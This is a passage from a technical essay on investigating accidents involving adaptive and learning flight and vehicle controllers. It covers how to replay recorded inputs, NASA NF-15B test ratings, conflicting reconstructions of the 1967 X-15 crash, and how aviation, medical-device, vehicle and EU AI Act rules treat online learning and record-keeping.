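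Intermediate signals, such as object classifications, can distinguish policies that issue the same commands. Between 5.6 and 2.5 seconds before the Tempe crash, the car travelled at a steady 44 to 45 mph while its software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, an unknown object, a vehicle again and then a bicycle, with several more changes in between. A policy that never detected the pedestrian might have held the same speed, but it could not have produced the recorded classifications.

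### What the learning changed

Once a candidate has passed, the investigator can examine how much the learning contributed to the accident by running the same recorded inputs through the acting policy, the last policy before the trip, and the baseline controller, all with learning switched off.

Suppose the acting policy commands a turn of 14 degrees at the swerve, the policy from before the trip commands 5, and the baseline controller commands 2. Then learning during the trip added 9 degrees and earlier learning added 3. If all three had commanded 14 degrees, a sensor fault or a shared weakness would be a more likely cause than learning. If the baseline controller had commanded 20 degrees, learning would have made the swerve milder.

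Each policy needs its own internal state, so the investigator should run the older policy on the recorded inputs, starting well before the swerve, to build up that state.

The recorded inputs can show what the baseline controller would have commanded at each point the robot reached, but not whether it would have reached those points. Once the two policies issue different commands, the baseline controller would have taken the robot along a different path, where its sensors would have recorded different inputs. At 1 metre a second, a 12-degree difference in heading puts the robot about 20 centimetres to the side after one second.

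Uber said its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact in the Tempe crash (Fortune, 2019). Recorded inputs are enough to test when braking would have started, but whether the car would have stopped in time needs a further calculation. At 45 mph, the car covers about 80 metres in four seconds, and stopping within that distance takes a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s². The original software allowed up to 7 m/s², so the car could plausibly have stopped in time. But Uber changed the software after the crash, so success in this case is weaker evidence of how it would handle other situations.

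### The NF-15B with learning on and off

To measure the full effect of learning, each policy has to control the machine itself. NASA did this with the NF-15B. To simulate a failure, engineers held the left half of the horizontal tail at its normal position for level flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. A pitch command then had only half its intended effect and also rolled the aircraft.

Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how hard it was to hold position precisely, from 1 (best) to 10. Without a failure, both gave a 2. These are their ratings with the failure, from Bosworth and Williams-Hayes:

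| Position of the jammed surface | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The roll problem mentioned earlier affected only pilot B, in two of the three cases. Pilot A gave two ratings with learning off, and the second was two points better because the pilot had become used to the failure and had begun, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally. The network never improved that pilot's rating by as much. If the flights with learning had always come second, the pilot's adaptation might have been attributed to the network.

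With the simulated canard failure, learning improved the gain margin as well as the phase margin. At the canard setting of −1.50, the gain of the pitch control loop could fall by about 18% without learning, and by about 44% with it, before the aircraft became unstable. To check such calculations, Bosworth computed the aircraft's response using weights recorded at different moments and found that the results lay on either side of the directly measured response.

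NASA then redesigned the learner. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, compares three versions with the tail surface jammed in its normal position.

| Version | Average rating for precise formation flying | Largest roll-rate error in a banking manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 4 | About 14 degrees a second |
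| Original learner | 5 | About the same or worse |
| Redesigned learner | 3 | 7 degrees a second |

Burken and colleagues cautioned that firm conclusions about the ratings would need more data. Because a pilot can't repeat exactly the same stick movements, they also compared the average and spread of the tracking errors. The redesigned learner did best on these too.

They had also fed inputs recorded with the original learner into the redesigned one. The redesigned learner responded to errors that the original had ignored, but those errors came from an aircraft under the original learner's control. Only the new flights could show what errors the aircraft would make with the redesigned learner.

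Investigators can rarely repeat a flight after a real accident, so they turn to simulation. In *RVPLAYER*, Choi, Cheng and Zhang describe a tool for drones and ground vehicles that estimates outside forces, such as wind, from the difference between the measured motion and the motion expected from the motors. It then applies those forces in a simulation with changed settings.

In one example, a drone crashed in a sharp turn during a gust of wind, long after someone had raised its speed-control gain from 0.6 to 5.7. Undoing that change in the simulation prevented the crash, while undoing an unrelated change did not. The average position error in faithful replays was less than 0.73 metres, which may be too large to determine whether a robot would have missed a scaffold by half a metre. The tests did not cover learning controllers, so an investigator would first have to check that the tool reproduces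 the original accident.

### How to report confidence

An investigator should give a confidence level for each finding, because the same evidence can settle one question and leave another open. The last column shows how the levels apply to the robot with one parameter.

| Level | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The recovered parameters and state have the same hash that the controller logged with the command | "θ was 0.330." |
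| Within tolerance | The replay passes all five tests, and its error stays below a limit set beforehand | "The replayed command is within 0.01 of the original." |
| Bounded | Several policies fit, but their answers fall within a known range | "θ was between 0.325 and 0.336." |
| Undetermined | Policies that fit give different answers, or essential records are missing | "We can't tell whether the filter would have limited the turn." |

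The last two examples can come from the same evidence. Suppose someone asks what the robot would have done with an input of 30. The possible values of θ give commands from 9.75 to 10.08 degrees, and the robot's safety filter limits turns to 10 degrees. The evidence bounds the command but doesn't establish whether the filter would have changed it.

Missing records can justify the lowest level even after a long investigation. The Iberian blackout panel said it could not identify why some generating units had disconnected before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings. A report should also list every rival reconstruction that the evidence has not ruled out, as the conflicting accounts of the 1967 X-15 crash show.

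## The X-15 crash of 1967 and its conflicting reconstructions

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up in a dive, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. It was the only one of the three X-15s with an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with such a controller. Engineers have given conflicting explanations of the controller's part in the crash. One influential team rebuilt the controller from published descriptions, without data from the flight.

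### The flight

The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* lists eight purposes for the flight. One was to operate a traversing probe, an instrument in a pod on the right wingtip that had not run on a high-altitude flight before. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 bomber releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet, and Adams starts the rocket engine |
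| 10:31:07 | The probe's motor begins to arc and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 10:31:40 | Adams starts a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, banks too far, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
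| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to drive the control surfaces rapidly back and forth |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. They also point to the main attitude instrument, which had two display modes. Adams's responses suggest that he mistook one mode for the other.

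The reconstructions disagree mainly about the oscillation in the last 17 seconds, and whether the controller's adaptation caused it.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

A small movement of an X-15's control surfaces turned it sharply in thick air but did almost nothing near the edge of space, so a single fixed gain could not suit both conditions equally well.

The MH-96 compared the turning rate the pilot requested with the rate the gyroscopes measured. It multiplied the difference by a gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly. Pitch, roll and yaw each had their own gain. Honeywell wanted each gain as high as possible, because a high gain corrects errors quickly. But above a critical gain, the aircraft and controller begin to oscillate, and this critical gain changed throughout the flight.

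The MH-96 therefore looked for the critical gain by trial. It raised the gain until a slight oscillation appeared, then lowered it. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the steps:

1. A band-pass filter picks out the frequency at which the control loop would oscillate.
2. A rectifier turns the filtered signal into a measure of the oscillation's size.
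3. The controller subtracts a fixed reference from this measure.
4. A motor lowers the gain if the result is positive and raises it if the result is negative.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the result as

y = |G(s)δ| − k

where δ is the controller's output, G(s) is the filter and k is the reference. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, gives the filter that the team used in its model:

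G(s) = s / (s² + 0.1s + π²)

This filter responds most strongly to oscillations at 0.5 cycles a second, which it multiplies by 10, while it multiplies those at 2 cycles a second by only about 0.085. Dydek set k to 0.2. If the controller's output swings by 0.05 either way at 0.5 cycles a second, the filtered signal peaks at 0.5, y peaks at 0.3, and the gain falls. With the same swing at 2 cycles a second, the filtered signal peaks at about 0.004, y stays close to −0.2, and the gain rises. Anyone who rebuilds the controller therefore has to get the filter's frequency right.

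Thompson and Welsh explain that in flight, turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements contained some of the frequencies that the filter let through, so these signals lowered the gain unnecessarily. A large, slow signal could instead push the electronics to their limits and mask the small oscillation, and the gain would then rise past its critical value.

The gain was away from its critical value most of the time, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). Pilots usually did not notice, and they preferred the MH-96 for re-entry to the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s.

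### What survived

According to NASA's 1971 report, the X-15 recorded the positions of the cockpit controls, servos and control surfaces, the controller's command signals, and the output of the gain computers. The recordings were accurate to within 3% of each sensor's full range. As with the Space Launch System, knowing the three gains is enough to identify most of the controller's policy at any moment.

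Gain values from the last flight survived as well. In 1970, Thompson and Welsh published a time history of the flight that includes altitude, pitch and roll angles, the position of one servo, and the pitch gain, which they describe as generally representative of the other two gains. Barshi and colleagues also plot the MH-96's gains during the flight.

The arcing also put noise into every channel of the data that the aircraft radioed to the ground, so a dip in a recorded gain during those 166 seconds could be a real change or a false reading. Thompson and Welsh interpreted the dips as real. By their account, the disturbance repeatedly pushed the gains below their critical values and slowed their return. The disturbance ended 44 seconds before the final oscillation began, so the data on that oscillation should be cleaner.

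### The first explanations

A joint Air Force and NASA board, which reported in January 1968, chose not to analyse the adaptive system's role in detail. It speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion. Barshi and colleagues later found no evidence that spatial disorientation had affected his performance during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

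NASA's engineers soon offered a technical explanation. The X-15 used the same pair of tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so a large pitch demand could leave nothing for roll. The surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees a second. On two earlier flights, the aircraft had briefly become uncontrollable in roll because pitch had taken all the available control. NASA's report includes a recording of one of these incidents, which began with a modest pitch command while the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above its critical value.

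The report describes the same chain of events in both earlier incidents. A large signal saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation that should have lowered the gain. The gain rose above its critical value, and the oscillation grew until the surfaces reached their maximum speed and then sustained itself. According to NASA, saturation also caused a loss of control on the last flight, immediately after the aircraft came out of the spin. The adaptation was part of the cause in at least the two earlier incidents, because it raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

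A speed limit makes an oscillation worse because it delays the correction. Suppose the controller orders a surface to swing 15 degrees either way once a second. To follow exactly, the surface would have to move at up to

2π × 15 ≈ 94 degrees a second

At 26 degrees a second, the control surface covers only 6.5 degrees in a quarter of a second, so it swings 6.5 degrees either way instead of 15. It keeps moving toward the commanded position until the two meet, so it reverses about 0.18 seconds after the command does, a lag of about 64 degrees of the cycle. That exceeds the NF-15B's phase margin of at most about 47 degrees. With this much delay, a movement meant to damp an oscillation can amplify it.

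### A controller rebuilt from published descriptions

About 40 years after the crash, Dydek and colleagues asked how the MH-96 had failed and whether a modern adaptive controller would have done better. They said flight-recorded data from the crash were not available, so they worked from the radio conversation between Adams and the ground and took their sequence of events from Jenkins's *Hypersonics Before the Shuttle* (2000).

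But Thompson and Welsh's time history, which includes the pitch gain, had been in print since 1970. NASA's 1971 report, one of Dydek and colleagues' main sources for the MH-96, refers readers to Thompson and Welsh for a more detailed account of the last flight.

The team built a simulated X-15 that could move and rotate in every direction, using aerodynamic data from flights, wind tunnels and theory. They rebuilt the MH-96 from published descriptions and replaced the pilot with an automatic controller that followed a planned altitude and speed. In a normal flight, the simulation stayed within about 1% of the maximum altitude and 3% of the maximum speed.

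To represent the electrical disturbance, they then assumed that the right tail surface lost 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the simulation. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading near the top of its climb, left the planned path and began to roll rapidly. The signal that adjusted the gain started to oscillate, and the aircraft went through accelerations that would have broken it apart.

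In the simulation, unlike the actual flight, the wing-rocking was not excessive and the aircraft never recovered from the spin. Dydek and colleagues attributed the second difference to Adams's recovery techniques, which their automatic pilot did not have.

They concluded that the MH-96 could not cope with the damaged surface, even by adapting its gains. A modern adaptive controller in the same simulation completed the flight. In his thesis, Dydek concludes that with such a controller all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe, "without a single exception". A later journal article by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, more cautiously examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the instability. In 2011 the IEEE Control Systems Society gave the article its magazine's outstanding paper award.

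### Where the simulation departs from the aircraft

The 2008 paper describes its result as "sufficient conditions that may have led to the crash". This is a reasonable claim about the simulation, but several of those conditions do not match what happened to the aircraft, as they would have to in order to explain the real crash.

| Feature | The aircraft | The simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the electrical disturbance | Lower gains, until the disturbance ended | 80% loss on the right tail surface |
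| Speed of the tail surfaces | At most 26 degrees a second | No stated limit |
| Notch filter against structural vibration | Present, and added a delay | Left out |
| Servo between controller and surface | Its own speed and travel limits | A simple multiplier |
| Pilot | Adams, using an instrument with two modes | Automatic controller on a planned path |

The assumed failure is the weakest point of Dydek and colleagues' simulation. They assume that a control surface lost most of its effect on one side, and they attribute the simulated drift in heading to this one-sidedness. Thompson and Welsh's gain record instead shows a controller whose corrections had become too weak. Barshi and colleagues trace the real drift to the wing-rocking manoeuvre, and suggest that Adams failed to correct it while misreading the instrument. Either cause can produce a drift of 15 degrees, so the drift does not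 show which explanation is right.

The simulated oscillation also occurred under different conditions, because the simulated aircraft never came out of the spin, whereas the real oscillation began seven seconds after Adams did. Dydek shows the simulated oscillation between 250 and 275 seconds, but warns that the model probably stops being accurate soon after the dive begins, somewhere between 250 and 300 seconds. The match most important to the explanation therefore comes at about the time the simulation becomes unreliable.

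NASA had already linked both the speed limit and the notch filter to oscillations. The filter kept the controller from shaking the tail at its natural frequency. NASA's 1971 report says that the delay it added caused another kind of oscillation, and that engineers had to lower the range of gains to reach an acceptable compromise. Dydek left the filter out because the simulated aircraft was rigid and had no structural vibration to suppress, but this also removed the delay. Without the filter or a speed limit, the simulation could not test whether these two had caused the real oscillation.

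The modern controller's success is doubtful for the same reasons. It overcame a failure that the team had assumed, in a model without the speed limit. It also relied on measurements of the aircraft's angles to the oncoming air, besides the turning rates that the MH-96 used. The simulation ignored sensor errors, but NASA describes the readings of these angles as unreliable at high altitude. On the last flight, Adams switched the source of these readings to an onboard computer while the computer's malfunction light was on. The modern controller may still be better than the MH-96, but this simulation does not show that it would have saved Adams.

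### NASA's second investigation

NASA reviewed the accident again in 2014 to settle what Dennehy and colleagues call "lingering questions" about the aircraft's systems, including its MH-96 adaptive controller. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) combined reconstructed flight data with a simulation of the MH-96 and reached new conclusions about why the controller behaved abnormally.

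Orr and Dennehy published a more detailed analysis in 2017. Using the flight data, they reproduced the oscillation and concluded that adaptation was not a causal factor. They traced the oscillation to the controller's filters, whose design did not account for how the actuators that move the surfaces behave at their maximum speed. A filter that works well when the surfaces follow every command can leave too little margin when they fall behind, as in the example with a lag of 64 degrees.

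This explanation has better support than the one from 2008. It uses measurements from the flight and includes the speed limit that the control surfaces reached in the final seconds. It also fits the trouble that NASA's engineers had with speed limits and filter delays before the aircraft flew with the MH-96. But it contradicts part of NASA's 1971 explanation, in which a gain that rose too far set off the oscillation. The recorded gains are the best evidence for deciding between the two, because they show what the adaptation did before and during the oscillation. Orr and Dennehy had those data and rejected adaptation as a cause.

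Their result still depends on a simulation, and reproducing an oscillation in simulation does not rule out other causes. Both teams also had an interest in the answer. Dydek and colleagues were proposing a replacement for controllers like the MH-96. Orr, the technical lead of NASA's review according to the speaker's biography in *X 15 lecture agenda*, had helped design the Space Launch System's adaptive gain, which draws on the MH-96. These interests are no reason to reject either result, but they make independent checks more valuable.

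Two of the three members of the 2008 team later worked on an adaptive controller that allows for limits on both how far and how fast control surfaces can move, described in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019). The paper presents a new design and does not defend the team's earlier account of the crash. Dydek and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to NASA's conclusions.

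### What it means to blame the adaptation

Orr also co-authored the presentation by Barshi and colleagues, which at first seems to disagree with the 2017 conclusion. It lists the design of the MH-96's adaptive gain control as a contributing factor, because that design let a fault in the system interfere with the pilot's control. It also says that the MH-96 was known to oscillate at or near its maximum gain, and that the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had switched the MH-96 off when he took direct control of the small rockets.

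These statements are easier to reconcile if the controller and its adaptation are considered separately. The MH-96 as a whole drove the surfaces back and forth, so switching it off would have stopped that motion. But a controller with the same filters and a fixed high gain might have caused the same motion. NASA's public page *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* still says that the "adaptive flight control system caused the vehicle to begin oscillating". This identifies the right controller, but a reader could easily conclude that its ability to adapt was at fault.

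The answer also depends on what the adaptation is compared with. An investigator could run two simulations of the final dive:

- In one, the gains stay fixed at the values recorded when the aircraft came out of the spin. If the oscillation still appears, later changes in the gains were not needed to cause it.
- In the other, the fixed-gain system from the other two X-15s replaces the MH-96. If the oscillation disappears, something about the MH-96 mattered, but this could be its filters, its high gains or both.

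Both results could be true. Adaptation might have set a high gain earlier in the flight, even if later changes in the gain didn't cause the final oscillation. It might even have reacted too slowly. According to NASA's 1971 report, the gain tended to stay at its maximum for too long during re-entry because slack in the mechanical controls delayed the oscillation that was supposed to lower it. In that case, faster adaptation would have helped. If an investigator reports only that "the adaptive controller failed", the manufacturer can't tell whether to remove the adaptation, speed it up or redesign a filter.

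### Rebuilding a controller from its design documents

When neither the controller nor its software survives, design documents may be the only way to run it again. They usually give its structure and equations, and recorded commands can help estimate numbers missing from the documents. But the documents describe the controller as engineers planned or first built it, and it may have changed since.

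A reconstruction based on the earliest design reports would not match the MH-96 that Adams flew, because engineers kept changing the controller. During development, they slowed its servos to match the control surfaces, made the gain fall faster, added a filter and a limiter to the gain computer's input, and lowered the range of gains. Before the tenth flight, they removed two connections between the axes. They later restored one for several flights, then removed it again.

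The aircraft also changed in September 1962, when NASA decided to fly the X-15 without its ventral rudder, a surface under the tail. This made the aircraft easier to control at high angles of attack when the stability system was off, but weakened its tendency to point straight ahead. Dydek and colleagues describe the rudder in their model as "a large ventral rudder", and several of their aerodynamic sources date from early 1962. If their data included the ventral rudder, the simulated aircraft may have resisted the drift in heading more strongly than the real one.

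An investigator can reduce these risks in five steps:

1. Use maintenance records to establish which version of the controller and machine was in operation on the day of the accident.
2. Include every known filter, delay and limit. Leave one out only after running the model with and without it, under conditions like those of the accident.
3. Compare the model with a normal run, including internal signals such as gains.
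4. Compare it with an earlier incident that played no part in building it.
5. Try other possible faults and report all those that fit the evidence.

Dydek and colleagues partly completed the third step by comparing typical gain changes with a published example from the MH-96. But the control surfaces rarely reach their maximum speed in a normal flight, so good agreement under those conditions is weak evidence about the final dive.

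The fourth step would have been a much harder test. NASA had published a recording of an earlier flight on which the X-15 lost roll control, and the recording's sawtooth shape shows that a servo had reached its speed limit. A model that treats the servo as a simple multiplier and sets no speed limit on the surfaces could not reproduce that shape. The mismatch would have shown that the model was missing something before anyone used it to explain the crash.

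The obvious alternative for the fifth step is to lower all three gains for 166 seconds and leave both tail surfaces intact. If that also led to a drift and a spin, the simulation could not show that a surface had lost its effectiveness.

Where recorded gains survive, as they did here, the investigator can also feed them directly into the model instead of calculating them with the rebuilt adaptation rule, so that an error in the rule cannot affect the result. If the oscillation appears, the investigator can compare the rule's calculated gains with the recorded ones separately. If it does not appear, the problem lies in the noisy record or in some other part of the model, and changing the adaptation rule until the simulated aircraft crashes would only hide that problem.

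## What regulators allow and what they require to be kept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not let machine-learning systems learn in flight, so an investigator should not have to recover overwritten weights from a certified European airliner. Regulators of medical devices and automated cars allow more change after approval. Most rules on evidence, however, are written for machines that stay the same until somebody alters them.

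### Aviation: fixed versions only

EASA's March 2024 guidance covers only models that are "frozen" when the agency approves them, and excludes online learning, in which a model changes during operation. The agency takes the same position on its newer draft rules. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, that online learning is "not permitted in certified environments". Developers have to train each new version offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented change.

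The draft rules are not yet law. EASA published them on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (EASA, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of its guidance, with comments open until 12 August. It covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), which the second issue left out. A developer can do all of this learning in a simulator and freeze the result before approval, so the change does not in itself permit learning in flight.

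The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a similar distinction in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, between "learned AI", which stays static in operation, and "learning AI", which keeps adapting. A developer can use flight data to train an improved version of a learned system, but each new version has to pass a safety assessment. The FAA considers it impossible to assess every version of a learning system, so the assessment would have to cover the learning process itself. It treats this kind of assessment as a research topic and suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, for example for continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

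The two agencies' terms may classify some controllers differently. A recurrent network with fixed weights is frozen if "frozen" refers to its parameters. But the FAA's test is whether the algorithm adapts in operation, and such a network can adapt through its memory. L1 adaptive control, whose constants also stay fixed, raises the same question. A regulator might also treat it as conventional control engineering, outside the rules on AI. An applicant should settle the classification with the agency early, because it determines which evidence the agency will expect.

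Aviation regulators are cautious even about frozen models, which do not learn during operation. EASA will at first refuse machine-learning components at the two highest levels of software and hardware assurance, which apply to the most safety-critical functions. The FAA suggests starting with functions whose failure would have minor consequences, and gaining experience with experimental aircraft and small drones. On its *WG-114* page, the European standards group EUROCAE lists ED-324, the planned standard for machine learning in aviation, as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

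### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began from a similar distinction in its 2019 discussion paper on AI in medical software, which defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Almost all the AI devices the FDA had authorised by then were locked.

Since then, the FDA has introduced the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer obtain approval for future changes together with the device. The agency's guidance of August 2025 asks for three things in the plan:

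- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The plan may include changes that software installs automatically and that differ between hospitals or patients. The FDA allows more adaptation than the aviation agencies, but only for changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand.

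This works well for a device that receives a new version every month. A controller that updates 50 times a second can't run a full test before each update, so its plan would have to limit what the updates can change. For example, a plan might let an insulin pump adjust one dosing factor by at most 10% from its approved value. The manufacturer could test the pump at both limits before approval, and the pump could record every change.

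### Automated driving: a safety case and monitoring

The newest rules come from the United Nations, whose vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A UN Regulation serves countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

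According to negotiation reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the Global Technical Regulation requires validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads.

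The published summaries of the two texts mention neither a ban on learning while driving nor permission for it. A safety case could in principle cover a car that learns, but the manufacturer would have to show that every policy the car might learn is safe enough, which is much harder than showing this for a single policy.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to be able to identify every software version of an approved system. It defines a software update as a package that upgrades the software, including any change to its configuration parameters. A car whose controller adjusts its own weights receives no package, so it is unclear whether the regulation covers those changes.

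| Regulator | Newest position | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Draft rules of November 2025 and draft guidance of June 2026 | Not permitted in certified systems |
| FAA | Roadmap of 2024 | A research topic that may need new rules |
| FDA | Guidance of August 2025 | Possible within limits approved in advance |
| United Nations | Regulations adopted in June 2026 | Depends on the manufacturer's safety case |

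### Tested versions or continuous adaptation

Testing is the main reason to allow only numbered versions. If a full set of tests takes eight hours, a controller that updates 50 times a second goes through 1.44 million versions in that time, so the results describe a version that no longer exists. The FAA also warns that a learning system can pick up anomalous or inaccurate information and become less safe than the system that passed the original assessment.

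Numbered versions also make investigations much easier, because investigators can use the version number to find the archived policy. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can track their inputs, processing and decisions. If every machine in a fleet runs the same version, a fault found in one can be repaired in all of them, although they all share the fault until then.

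The case for continuous adaptation is strongest when a machine changes faster than engineers can release a new version. In the NF-15B's most severe simulated canard failure, adaptation kept the aircraft much further from instability than it would have been without adaptation. A pilot in that situation cannot wait eight hours for a test. Slow changes matter too, because a fixed policy can become unsafe as wear makes the machine differ from the one that passed the tests.

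Supporters of fixed versions can reply that engineers should train the policy for damage in advance. The simulated drone tests in *MAVEN* partly support this, since a broadly trained fixed policy coped well with damage within the range of its training but usually failed beyond it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well engineers can foresee what will happen to the machine.

What regulators allow also depends on whether engineers can limit what the learning does. The Space Launch System has only three adaptive gains, so engineers can test all eight combinations of their upper and lower limits, then add tests of values in between and of rapid changes. A network with 10,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such combinations, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Limiting each weight does little to make such a network testable, so engineers have to limit its commands instead, with a safety filter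 or a baseline controller.

The ban on online learning is therefore reasonable for large networks that directly control an aircraft. It is harder to justify for a controller that adjusts only a few gains within narrow, tested limits, especially if a baseline controller can take over. For slow changes, engineers can let a second copy of the controller learn without controlling the machine, then test it and release it as a numbered version. That doesn't help after sudden damage, where the evidence for adaptation is strongest.

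### What aviation and vehicle rules require

EASA expects an applicant to provide a way to record the data needed to explain an AI system's behaviour after a flight. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates. For accident investigations, the data should be sufficient to:

- reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs
- show when communication or cooperation between the system and its user got worse
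- identify unexpected behaviour

A separate recorder can store this data. The guidance also calls for the results of the system's own monitoring, such as whether its inputs were within the range it was designed for.

The list does not include weights. This makes sense for a frozen model, because an investigator with the inputs and the archived version can rerun the decision, provided the internal state is also available or can be rebuilt. If EASA ever allowed online learning, the same record would no longer be enough, because the inputs and outputs rarely determine the weights. EASA would have to add snapshots or an update log to the list.

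After an aviation accident, EU Regulation 996/2010 requires everyone involved to take all necessary steps to preserve documents, material and recordings related to the event. In the United States, the aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and all records until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of them. A snapshot of a learning controller would very probably count as a recording or record under these rules. The rules are less clear about weights that exist only in working memory, which the next update will overwrite.

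The rules for cars have a similar gap. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to record events such as switching the system on and handing control back to the driver. The software version at the time of each event must be identifiable. That version identifies the policy that acted if the car's weights are fixed, but only the policy from which learning started if the car learns while driving. The 2026 regulations also contain data-recording requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, negotiators were still amending these shortly before the vote.

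### Event logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets general rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for sensitive uses, such as running critical infrastructure, and certain safety components of products. The Act applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly, through the rules of their own sectors. EASA wrote its draft rules of November 2025 partly to bring the Act's requirements into aviation rules.

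The Act does not forbid learning in operation. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". If a high-risk system keeps learning in operation, Article 15 requires its developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, an inspection robot that swings too wide around scaffolds collects no data close to them, so it may never correct the error. Recital 155, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives continued learning as a reason for providers, the companies that develop or market a system, to monitor it after sale. A recital explains the purpose of a law but does not create a duty by itself.

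According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which covers record-keeping, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These include the times of use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

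Article 12 does not mention weights, snapshots or learning rates, but a learning controller arguably still has to log something about its updates. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial, even if the system makes them by learning. A provider who relies on this exception needs evidence that the learning stayed within the planned limits. This requirement is an interpretation, and a log of each parameter's largest and smallest values might satisfy it, though such a log would not identify the acting policy.

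The Act requires providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An investigator who arrives after that may find that the logs have been lawfully deleted.

### Does continued learning break the rule on altering a system?

Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as those that lead to death, serious harm to health or serious damage to property. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The provider has to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There is also a final deadline, which runs from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

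- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay. Under Article 73(6), it must also tell the authorities about any planned alteration before it performs "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes. The paragraph does not require it to wait for their permission.

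Suppose the inspection robot is a high-risk system and injures a worker, then keeps learning on its normal rounds. Read literally, Article 73(6) does not cover that learning, because it concerns investigations by the provider and the robot's normal rounds are not part of one. It also binds only the provider, while a deployer may be operating the robot. And it applies to investigations that follow the report, which may come 15 days after the accident. On eight-hour shifts, the robot would make 21.6 million updates in that time.

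The history of the wording supports the literal reading. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices contains almost the same sentence about altering "the device or a sample of the batch". Its drafters were thinking of physical products, which do not change their own design before an examination.

The rule can arguably be read more broadly. It exists so that authorities can still find the cause, and continued learning can destroy evidence of the cause as thoroughly as a repair. The argument is strongest if the provider tests the robot with learning switched on, because the investigation then alters the system. A provider that knowingly let learning overwrite the weights would also struggle to argue that it was cooperating with the authorities, as the same paragraph requires.

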